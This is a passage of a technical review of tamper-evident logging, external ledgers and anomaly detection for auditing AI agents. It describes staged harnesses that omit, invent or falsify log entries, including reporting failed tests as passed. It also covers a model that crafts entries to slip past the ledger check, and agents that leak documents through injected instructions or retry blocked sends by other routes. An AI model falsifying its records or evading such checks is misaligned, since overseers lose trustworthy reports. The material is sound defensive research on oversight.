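Their experiments don't show that a blockchain is better than the alternatives. Only the blockchain configuration let an outsider check the log without trusting one of the parties, but it was also the only one with an outside anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues left a comparison with other anchors to future work. For the document agent, a much simpler arrangement might be enough, in which the firm sends each day's root to its outside auditor, who keeps it.

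### What an anchor catches: 600 entries

Zhou tested how much of a log an anchor protects. The log had 600 entries, and an auditor held Merkle roots taken after entry 200 and entry 400. Zhou altered the log in three ways, ran CATP's own check on each version, and then compared it with the auditor's roots.

Zhou tested CATP's own check and an auditor's check on a 600-entry log. The auditor had a root computed over the first 400 entries. When Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, CATP's check accepted it because a shortened chain is still a valid chain, but the auditor detected the cut because the root can't be reproduced from only 350 entries. When Zhou cut the log to 550 entries, both checks accepted it, because the first 400 entries still matched the root and the auditor had no evidence that entries 551 to 600 had existed. Both checks detected an edit to entry 100.

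The auditor could therefore miss the loss of up to 200 entries, all those after entry 400. An anchor at entry 600 would have exposed the cut to 550, but only if the firm had published it before the attacker acted. Publishing anchors more often shrinks the gap, but an outage in publication widens it again. Zhou counted entries and did not measure how long a cut would go unnoticed.

A CATP anchor is about 190 bytes regardless of the log's length, and preparing one for 50,000 entries took 1.1 seconds. But the released program only prepares anchors, so users have to arrange to publish them, and Zhou didn't measure what that costs. Dos Santos reports a similar gap in NeuroSploit, his own tool for security testing with agents. Its hash chain passed tests for altered, removed and reordered records, but anchoring had only been designed, not built. A buyer offered a "tamper-evident log" should ask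 where its anchors are published and who holds them.

### The Flight Recorder's tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder one layer at a time on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They tampered with the log at ten positions, eight spread through the interior plus the last two events, and ran the verifier each time. The table shows at how many positions the verifier detected the tampering.

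| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With anchors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Ordinary logging without a chain detected nothing, and no configuration raised a false alarm.

The only miss was the last event in the log. Each event in the Flight Recorder stores the hash of the event before it, so no event stores the hash of the last one. Bindschaedler and colleagues report this result as a 90% detection rate, but the percentage depends on their choice of ten positions. The chain reliably catches an edit or deletion anywhere except at the end, which is where an attacker who has just done something wrong will most want to tamper.

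Merkle batches close this gap because the recorder stores the hash of every event when it seals an epoch, so an altered last event no longer matches its stored hash. The test favoured this method because its 10,000 events divided exactly into epochs of 100, which put the last event in a sealed epoch. An event in an unfinished epoch wouldn't yet have that protection. An attacker who controls the machine could also rebuild a sealed tree, unless its root is stored somewhere else. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting whether the end of a log has been cut off after a takeover requires a copy of the log on another machine.

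A fork is a second history that shares its beginning with the real one. The firm could keep one version in which nobody approved the press email, and show a regulator another in which alvarez did. Each version is a correct chain with correct Merkle trees, so no check on a single log can reveal the fork. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored the original history, recorded a forked one with a separate recorder, and compared the forked epochs with the anchored roots. The comparison showed a mismatch in all ten cases.

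These results come from a single run of each test, with correctly working software and known types of tampering. They confirm that the layers behave as the mathematics predicts, but they are not evidence about attackers who steal keys, delay the anchors or find bugs in the recorder.

### Latency, storage and cost

The protection adds very little time or storage. On the synthetic workload, ordinary JSON logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and logging with every layer switched on took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the recorder as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals. The increase over ordinary logging is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes.

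Most events are this fast, but about one in a hundred takes longer because it completes an epoch. Building the tree and linking the epoch took about 4 milliseconds, and preparing and signing the blockchain transaction raised the total to about 30 milliseconds. A company could sign and send the transaction in the background.

The only real agent data in these tests came from five recorded runs of SWE-agent on programming tasks, with 38 events in total. Replaying them through the recorder added a median of about 14 microseconds per event. The runs contained no approvals or delegation, so they provide little evidence of how the recorder would perform with the document agent.

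To estimate the cost of anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 transactions on a test network, measured the computation each one used, and projected fees from assumed prices, including $2,500 for one ether. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on the main one.

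Smaller epochs cost more but leave fewer events unanchored. At one event per second, epochs of 1,000 events would leave up to 17 minutes of activity unanchored and cost 23 cents on the rollup for the same 100,000 events. Epochs of ten would reduce that to 10 seconds and cost about $23. Real agents work in bursts, so the length of unanchored activity would vary.

CATP is much slower, adding a median of 85 milliseconds to each tool call. This figure also covers loading the policy, deciding whether to allow the action and forcing the record onto the disk before the agent may proceed, so it can't be compared directly with the Flight Recorder's. Waiting for the record to be saved lets CATP block any action it can't record. Zhou measured the delay on a single laptop-class computer, using prepared tool calls instead of a working agent. Either system's overhead would be hard to notice in an agent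 that waits seconds for its model's next reply.

### After a compromise

Schneier and Kelsey's limit applies to all of these methods, which protect only the entries a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. Erasing keys protects every entry up to the takeover except the one in progress, whose code an attacker can still forge if they arrive before the machine has replaced the key. Anchors alone protect entries only up to the last published root, so an operator who expects trouble can leave more entries unprotected by delaying the next anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore suggest that an outsider watch whether anchors arrive on schedule.

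A firm with a reliable connection can do better by sending each entry to a separate, trusted machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey regarded this as the obvious solution and designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. An agent that calls a model over the internet at every step is rarely offline, so most firms could do this. An auditor with the second copy would have noticed the cut from 600 entries to 550. The erased keys and anchors would still be useful if the auditor didn't trust whoever ran the second machine.

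Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. In their design, a program that submits an event immediately receives a signed root covering it and passes that root to independent auditors. The operator then can't drop or change the event without failing an audit, even if the program helps. This only works if the program submitted the event correctly.

The log doesn't show when a takeover happened. An investigator has to date it from other evidence, such as a login record or a change to the harness's code, and treat every later entry as suspect. Those later entries may pass every check, because an attacker can chain, sign and anchor entries that were false when written.

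## Why an intact log can still be incomplete or false

A harness can write a false or incomplete log even when no attacker has interfered, and the hashes, signatures and anchors will still verify. The document agent's firm could therefore hold an intact log for March and still be unable to prove its claim that "a person approves every external email". Zhao identifies the records that could prove it. Dai and colleagues built a separate record of this kind for coding agents and tested how well it exposed false logs.

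### Three possible verdicts

"A person approves every external email" is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify a version of the policy, a period or the records that would settle it. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
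- the rule for reaching a verdict

The firm has to settle all four before anyone reaches a verdict. In Zhao's version, the claim is that all the external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March complied with version 3 of P-7, the policy that requires an approved grant for each. This claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one approval can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. Zhao prefers batches because asking people to confirm every email may encourage them to approve automatically.

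The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each one met the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one of those emails violated the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. An undecidable claim may well be true, but the surviving records are also consistent with a violation.

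### Two histories with the same log

Zhao shows, in a simplified model, that an auditor who reads only the agent's log and follows a sound rule can never reach the verdict "supported". A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. In the model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave actions out but never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.

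Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, a and b. Both have valid grants and both appear in the log. Now imagine a different history in which the agent also sends email c, without a grant, and the harness leaves c out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log has the same input and must return the same verdict:

log(a, b) = log(a, b, c with c omitted)

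verdict(a, b) = verdict(a, b, c with c omitted)

A sound rule can return only "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the history that includes c and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it.

If the audited party writes a log alone, nobody can prove from that log that it is complete, because the same entries could come from a history with one more violation that was never recorded. Sealing the log more securely doesn't help, because the hashes, the signatures and any root that an outside party holds depend only on the entries, so they are identical in both histories. The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent's interface recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist in a history where nobody approved it.

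An intact log does not prove that its contents are complete and true. An auditor may still have good reason to trust the log of a well-tested harness, but that trust rests on the tests.

The gateway's log can distinguish the two histories, because it contains two emails in one and three in the other. This works only if every external email has to pass through the gateway, a requirement Zhao calls coverage. If the agent can send email another way, a violation could again leave all the records unchanged.

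When a product advertises complete logs, it is useful to check which actions they cover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence records as "complete by construction" because the system produces one for every decision it makes. The records may be complete for those decisions, but an email that never reaches the system produces no record, so a buyer would still need evidence that the agent can't send email another way.

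### One violation is enough

The claim is much easier to refute than to support, because one counterexample refutes it, while supporting it requires accounting for every email. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email covered by the claim, and the authorization server's log contains no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, every history consistent with these records includes a violation, so the verdict is "contradicted" even if the firm has lost other logs.

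Three of the emails in Zhao's constructed case show how this works.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the lawyer, 4 March | Names grant g-5531 | User "alvarez" approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered, with matching recipient and attachment | Met P-7 |
| To the press, 6 March | Confirmation in the chat interface, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered, with matching attachment | Violated P-7 |
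| A fourth email, missing from the agent's log | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The lawyer's email met the policy, but the March claim also covers every other email with an attachment. The press email alone contradicts the claim. Without it, the auditor could not tell whether the claim was true until they had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

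The fourth email looks the most suspicious because the agent's signed log lists only three, but it doesn't contradict the claim. The claim covers only emails the agent sent, and a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

The verdict on the press email also depends on the agent's own log, because the gateway shows only that somebody sent the email from the account. Zhao can rely on the log entry because the model assumes that the audited party never invents actions. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but an intruder who controlled the harness might do so to hide who sent the email. Zhao also hasn't tested the method on real auditors or agents. Testing it would mean planting known violations, removing some of the records and counting how often the verdicts were right.

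### Sixteen frameworks and one hash chain

Dai and colleagues drop the assumption that every logged action took place. In their study, the harness may omit, invent or change entries during the run or afterwards.

None of the sixteen existing frameworks checked, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework itself. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework wrote the log itself. The other thirteen had nothing comparable.

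Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged each framework from its source code in three separate passes, and had to quote the file and lines behind each verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the exercise and also found no outside record. Two people re-judged 33 of the model's verdicts, none of them about outside records, and agreed with 26, one too few to meet the 80% threshold that Dai and colleagues had set in advance. The result therefore rests mainly on models' reading of code. It also describes the frameworks as released, and a firm can add its own gateway to any of them.

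Even basic protection against tampering appears to be rare. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

Dai and colleagues then tested what a hash chain would add. They built one into aider, an open-source harness for programming tasks, and modified aider to falsify its log while running. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In 14 others, it added a statement that the model had re-run all the tests and every one had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers staged these falsifications, so the results don't show how often logs are false in real incidents.

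The missing tool calls in SWE-agent's logs were not staged. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests another, but saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In the 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs. Of these, 21 were missing because the model had sent several calls at once and 14 because of an unsupported argument. Dai and colleagues couldn't explain the other two.

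SWE-agent didn't carry out the calls it refused, so these gaps would conceal only attempts, such as a refused attempt to send an email. An investigator who wanted to know whether an agent had been refused and then tried another way could read the whole log and find no record of the refusal.

Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a log alone whether it is one of the 33.

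### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false log from inconsistencies within it. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on real production failures and six from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. For 115 of the logs, they made a copy with one entry removed, changed or added. Three models and a panel of 20 people then judged the altered and unaltered logs, without seeing both versions of the same log.

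| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered | Removed entries noticed | Added entries noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs as altered. Its detection rate was about 44 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, the same gap as Sonnet's, so it may have flagged logs more readily rather than distinguished them better. Every reader missed removed entries more often than added ones. DeepSeek caught 22% of removals, barely above its false-alarm rate.

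These figures apply to careful alterations, and cruder ones would be easier to catch. Dai and colleagues revised their alteration script five times, until Sonnet could pick the altered log from a side-by-side pair only 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek was right 61% of the time on the same pairs, so the alterations still left some clues. The human readers were volunteers whom the researchers knew, and professional auditors might do better.

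Dai and colleagues also showed two of the models, Sonnet and DeepSeek, the logs that aider had falsified while running, and asked directly whether each log was faithful. Sonnet rejected all 14 logs with the invented sentence, and DeepSeek rejected 11. But when they asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. Neither model could recognise when a reply was missing. Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a reply removed, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest logs.

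The logs were still very useful for finding bugs. Sonnet identified the fault in 91% of runs with the harness's log, compared with 17% with only the final code. The other two models showed a similar improvement.

However, all three models overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote passages from the log and label each one as corroborated or as only the agent's own account. A mechanical rule then checked who had written each passage and counted it as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words, even tool output the harness had recorded. Sonnet labelled 87% of its passages as corroborated, but only 69% met the rule's test. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. A firm that uses a model to review logs should therefore check the evidence behind the model's conclusions separately.

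### How the second writer works

Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities from outside the harness. A logging proxy, which relays messages between the harness and the model, copies every request and reply. Another recorder logs every process that starts and every file that changes during the run. Both write to an append-only, hash-chained ledger that the harness is not supposed to be able to alter, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. A small program also copies the harness's own log as it grows, so that an auditor can detect later edits.

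*AgentSight* (2025) observed agents from outside before Dai and colleagues did, using eBPF to read an agent's encrypted traffic with the model and monitor its system calls. Dai and colleagues add a systematic comparison between the outside record and the harness's log, and test how many false logs the comparison exposes.

The comparison divides both records into units, each consisting of one passage of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. It then runs in both directions:

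- The *query* looks for units that are in the ledger but missing from the harness's log. These are omissions.
- The *reverse check* looks for units that are in the harness's log but missing from the ledger. These are inventions or altered entries.

Suppose the document agent's model issues a call to email the newspaper and the harness leaves the call out of its log. The proxy has a copy of the call, so the query reports the omission. If the harness instead adds a line of made-up model output saying that alvarez approved the email, the reverse check finds no such line in the model's replies and reports the addition.

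Programs carry out both checks, so the result doesn't depend on a reader noticing anything. Each log format needs a rule for dividing its logs into units, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code. Most formats also need a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add, such as an error message. These exemptions largely determine how many honest logs the reverse check flags.

On the original 140 runs, simply giving the model readers the ledger changed their rate of identifying the fault by about two percentage points or less. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether the ledger helped the readers notice alterations.

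### What the comparison found

The query and reverse check together found all 28 logs that aider had falsified while it was running. In the other tests, Dai and colleagues altered copies of finished logs.

| Runs | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| 140 original runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured, because the checks could see the originals |
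| Held-out runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two harnesses added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out runs are a more realistic test than the original ones because the checks ran on one log at a time, as they would in an audit. The checks found 43 of 44 removed entries, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 added ones.

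The number of false alarms on these runs is hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues adjusted the reverse check's exemptions to the same logs on which they counted false alarms. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs, or 32%. Most were flagged because the harness had recorded a final tool output at the end of the run without sending it back to the model, so the proxy had no copy. Dai and colleagues had exempted this mismatch for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the held-out logs. With every exemption in place, the check flagged only one log.

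To get a cleaner measurement, they fixed all the rules and exemptions before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The query correctly reported omissions in 15 of those unaltered logs, which were SWE-agent logs with missing tool calls. It missed four other SWE-agent logs that lacked calls because of its thresholds.

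When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a run on a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so it was not simply too lenient to flag anything. Even so, zero false alarms in 84 logs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. All three log formats had also appeared in the held-out test, so the result shows that the rules carried over to another company's model, but not that they would work on an unfamiliar harness. A firm that adopts the method for a new harness might initially see a false-alarm rate closer to 32% than to zero.

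A model that knew the rules tried to add entries that would escape detection. In the first round, 35 of its 100 attempts got past the original reverse check. In the second round, none of its 50 attempts got past a repaired version.

### What the second writer depends on

The method assumes that the harness can reach the model only through the proxy and can't write to the ledger. In the earlier runs, this depended partly on the harnesses behaving well. Both recorders used the same database account and the harness had access to its credentials, so it could have added false entries to the ledger, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the recorders separate accounts and confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs on the first three harnesses.

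It also assumes that the operator is honest, because the operator runs the recorders, owns the database and can remove its protections. Zhao's model helps show when this matters. If the firm is checking a harness it bought from someone else, its own ledger is an independent record, but if a regulator is checking the firm, the ledger can't support the firm's claim by itself because it belongs to the firm.

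The operator can't change the model provider's copies of the model calls, so they provide another way to check the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. Running the checks on the provider's copies also gave the same results. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched. A firm whose contract requires the provider to store nothing may not have these copies.

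The provider's copy also contains only what the harness sent and received. If a harness gave the model false information and wrote the same falsehood in its log, the log would match the provider's copy. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying a harness to report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the log. The modification took effect in 11 of 14 runs. The recorder outside the harness had logged each test process's exit code, which indicates whether the process succeeded. Comparing these codes with the harness's log exposed all 11 false reports and raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

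The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so if a harness changes it, the ledger may contain only the exit code of the process that produced it, which is much less informative than the full output. The reverse check also doesn't cover the prompts that a harness writes, because the ledger has no independent copy of what the user typed. If the document agent's log contained an instruction from alvarez to email the newspaper, the check couldn't establish that alvarez had given it. The firm would need a record from the system where employees type their requests.

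The overhead is modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. In the main GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, largely because it stored repeated copies of files that two harnesses kept rewriting. Dai and colleagues calculate that 1.08 times the space of the logs would be enough.

These experiments provide limited evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. All five harnesses ran programming tasks lasting at most seven minutes, under a single operator. None of the tasks involved human approval or an email to another company. For the document agent, the proxy would record the recipient the model requested. If a faulty address book then substituted a newspaper's address, the firm would need the mail gateway's log to find out where the email went.

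## How deviations from expected behaviour are flagged

A detector can flag the document agent's email to the newspaper only by comparing it with some expectation of what the agent does or should do, because even a complete and accurate log doesn't show whether the agent should have sent it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls this comparison anomaly detection and treats explaining a failure as a separate task.

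The expectation can come from a hand-written rule, a pattern in past runs, or a language model that judges the trace.

| Source of the expectation | What it needs | What it can catch | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A precise limit on the agent's authority, and log fields that settle whether the agent kept to it | Violations that somebody anticipated | Before an action, if the rule depends only on that action and earlier ones |
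| Learned pattern | Past runs that somebody has good reason to think were normal | Unfamiliar sequences or contents, including ones nobody anticipated | Before an action, or after the run |
| Model's judgement | The trace, usually the user's request, and computing power for every check | Actions that don't fit the request, even if no rule covers them | During or after the run, or before an action if the agent waits for the verdict |

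### Two rules for the document agent

Suppose the firm adds this rule: "The agent may email papers on a legal matter only to addresses on that matter's approved list. Hold any other email for a reviewer." A program can apply this rule before the email leaves, because it needs only the address and the list. But it has to run the check after the address-book lookup, because the model may have named the recipient only as "outside counsel".

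When the rule runs at the right point, it stops the email to the newspaper whether the cause was a planted instruction, a hostile employee or a bad lookup. It won't stop the agent from sending the lawyer the wrong document, because no rule covers that.

The firm also adds a rule about retries: "If a check blocks the agent from sending a file outside the firm, hold any later action in the same run that would send the same file outside by any route. Show the reviewer the earlier block." Suppose the recipient rule blocks the newspaper email and the agent then tries to upload the paper to a public file-sharing site. The recipient rule covers only email, but the retry rule holds the upload because the file has the same fingerprint and both tools can send files outside the firm.

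This rule needs a more complete log than the recipient rule does, because the log has to include refused actions, which SWE-agent's logs often lacked. Someone also has to list every tool that can send a file outside the firm. The rule fails if the agent copies the text into a new file, because the new file has a different fingerprint. The firm could instead hold every outward action after a refusal, but a reviewer would then have to clear each email the agent resends after correcting a mistyped address.

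Neither rule would work if the firm had written only that the agent "may share documents with relevant parties as needed." The log records the newspaper's address, the file and the time, but not whether the newspaper was a relevant party or whether sharing was needed. A partner at the firm might say that a newspaper is obviously not a relevant party, while an employee who wanted publicity for the case might disagree, even if both accepted every log entry as true. More logging wouldn't settle the matter, because the firm never decided what the agent was allowed to do.

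Chetan Arora, an educator at Monash University, uses the term "delegated-autonomy boundary" for the point at which an agent exceeds the authority it was given. He told The Indian Express that current monitoring is likely to miss an agent that uses an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended. Precise rules have the same weakness if they name the permitted tools but not the permitted uses.

### Short sequences of calls

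A learned pattern can flag behaviour that no rule covers. Denning's statistical profiles described how people used a computer, and in 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied a similar idea to programs. While a program worked normally, they recorded its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system (for example, to open a file). They collected the short sequences that occurred in these calls and treated any sequence missing from the collection as a sign of an intrusion.

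Current log analysis often has a similar structure. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes a common pipeline that splits a log into sessions or windows, converts each into a form that software can compare, and computes an anomaly score.

The same method works on tool calls. Suppose the firm collects every sequence of three consecutive calls from two normal runs of the document agent.

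| Normal run | Calls | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
| A | list, read, read, look up, email | list–read–read; read–read–look up; read–look up–email |
| B | list, read, look up, email | list–read–look up; read–look up–email |

The baseline contains four different sequences, since both runs end in the same way. In a new run, a planted instruction supplies the newspaper's address, so the agent skips the address book and calls list, read, read, email. The baseline contains list–read–read but not read–read–email, so half of the new run's sequences are unfamiliar and the detector flags the run.

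The detector also makes mistakes. It raises a false alarm if the agent reads three files in a row for an honest summary, because the sequence read–read–read is new. It raises no flag if a faulty address book returns the newspaper's address, because the calls are the same as in run B. The firm can prevent the false alarm by collecting more normal runs, but that won't help it catch the faulty lookup because this detector ignores the recipient.

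*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also records whether each argument in a tool call came from the user's prompt or from a tool's output, and whether that output came from a trusted source. It learns patterns from known legitimate runs and blocks any action that isn't consistent with them before the agent takes it. If the document agent took a recipient's address from an untrusted file, that could be enough to block the email, even if the order of the calls was familiar.

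### How TraceAegis builds a baseline

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) check both the order and the contents of an agent's tool calls. Their detector uses only the order of the calls and each tool's input and output, all of which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It doesn't need the prompts or the model's reasoning, which a firm may be unable to get.

Their main example is an agent for a clinic. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each of those departments. TraceAegis builds its baseline from normal runs in four steps:

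1. It sorts the tools into levels according to their positions in past runs. The keyword tool is at level 1, the triage tool at level 2 and all the department tools at level 3, because normal runs use the departments in any order.
2. It splits each run into execution units, which are single paths down through the levels. A run that uses orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, keywords–triage–orthopaedics and keywords–triage–psychiatry. A run that uses them in the opposite order produces the same two units.
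3. A language model extracts the conditions that led to the action in each unit, such as knee pain before a referral to orthopaedics.
4. The model merges the conditions of units with the same sequence of tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule is that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis then checks a new run in two stages. The structural check looks for units that never occurred in the normal runs, such as the agent contacting orthopaedics before using the triage tool. If every unit appeared in the normal runs, the semantic check compares the conditions. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass the structural check but fail the semantic one.

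The structural check would accept the document agent's run with the faulty address book. The semantic check might flag it if the newspaper's address didn't resemble the recipients in past runs.

The semantic check is lenient. A language model compares the conditions step by step, and two sets match if at least one item in the first is similar in meaning to an item in the second. An empty entry matches anything. Matching by meaning prevents false alarms when one patient reports "chest pain" and another "chest discomfort", but a run can also pass because one symptom matches even though several others don't.

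### TraceAegis's results

Liu, Ruan and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic agent and a second agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It contains 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar, malicious sequence of calls, and the other half have a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatry referral for back pain.

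The table compares five language models working alone with the same models inside TraceAegis. Each cell gives precision (the share of flagged traces that were abnormal), then recall (the share of abnormal traces that were flagged).

| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.2% / 76.0% | 72.2% / 93.3% | 98.1% / 34.7% | 76.7% / 71.3% |
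| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5% / 77.7% | 92.7% / 97.0% | 95.5% / 49.0% | 94.0% / 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.8% / 58.3% | 85.7% / 94.0% | 89.3% / 39.0% | 98.9% / 86.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.5% / 81.8% | 91.8% / 96.7% | 96.6% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% / 77.7% | 96.7% / 96.3% | 95.0% / 75.7% | 93.0% / 93.3% |

TraceAegis improved recall in all ten comparisons, but precision fell in five of them. Recall rose most for traces with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. On the purchasing agent, GPT-OSS found 13 of these 150 traces by itself and 130 with TraceAegis. This makes sense because a model can't easily identify a supplier audit as the services division's responsibility without data on how the company handled past requests.

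The introduction to *TraceAegis* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing. These scores don't match any row of the paper's results. TraceAegis did best on healthcare with DeepSeek-V3, scoring 0.965 there and 0.932 on purchasing, and no model reached 0.96 on purchasing. The introduction may have swapped the two agents' scores.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also removed parts of TraceAegis to find out which ones mattered. Without the levels and execution units, its F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek. Both models scored higher with no baseline (0.865 and 0.850), so a badly built baseline can be worse than none. Without the units, the learned rules mixed gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into a single pattern, and one of the conditions left out the oncology visit.

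Removing the conditions lowered the scores much less, to 0.892 with GPT-OSS and 0.908 with DeepSeek, and recall stayed around 92%. This is surprising, since half of the abnormal traces supposedly had familiar sequences that a structural check should accept. Either this version still checked the content in some way, or many of those sequences were less familiar than labelled.

TraceAegis also did well in a test at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. It found 132 of 140 crafted anomalies in the sequence of calls. In one attack, planted content made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Liu, Ruan and colleagues report the result as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, because all 140 cases were abnormal. They don't report how often TraceAegis flagged the company's normal runs, so the test doesn't show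 how much work it would create for reviewers.

Someone also has to supply suitable examples for each new job. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists the need for labelled templates for every scenario as a limitation of TraceAegis. The firm using the document agent would need enough runs to cover the agent's ordinary work, and reason to believe that none of them included a leak.

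### Training a model to find faults

A model can learn to recognise faulty runs in general, instead of comparing each trace with one agent's history. It needs examples of faults to do this, but most collections of agent traces contain only successful runs. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore made faulty traces from good ones.

They started with expert traces from AgentBank, a dataset that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. A model checked the traces for sound logic and kept 34,436 of 37,625. The researchers then chose a step, usually near the middle of the trace, and inserted one of three kinds of fault:

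- In a *task failure*, the agent reasons incorrectly, or uses the wrong tool or invalid arguments.
- In an *inefficiency*, it goes round in a loop or takes a detour but still finishes the task.
- In an *unwarranted continuation*, it carries on although the task is impossible or already complete.

The researchers inserted a fault into each trace and had a language model write the rest so that it followed from the fault. Because they knew where each fault was, they could label its location automatically. They paired 31,742 faulty traces with their originals, for a total of 63,484. Human reviewers checked 500 of the traces and agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

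Liu, Zhang and colleagues used these traces to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with untrained models. To get credit for locating a fault, a model had to name the exact step and describe the fault in roughly the right words.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Faults located |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 83% | 82% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79% | 69% | 6% |
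| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76% | 70% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 69% | 65% | 9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained | 68% | 28% | 3% |

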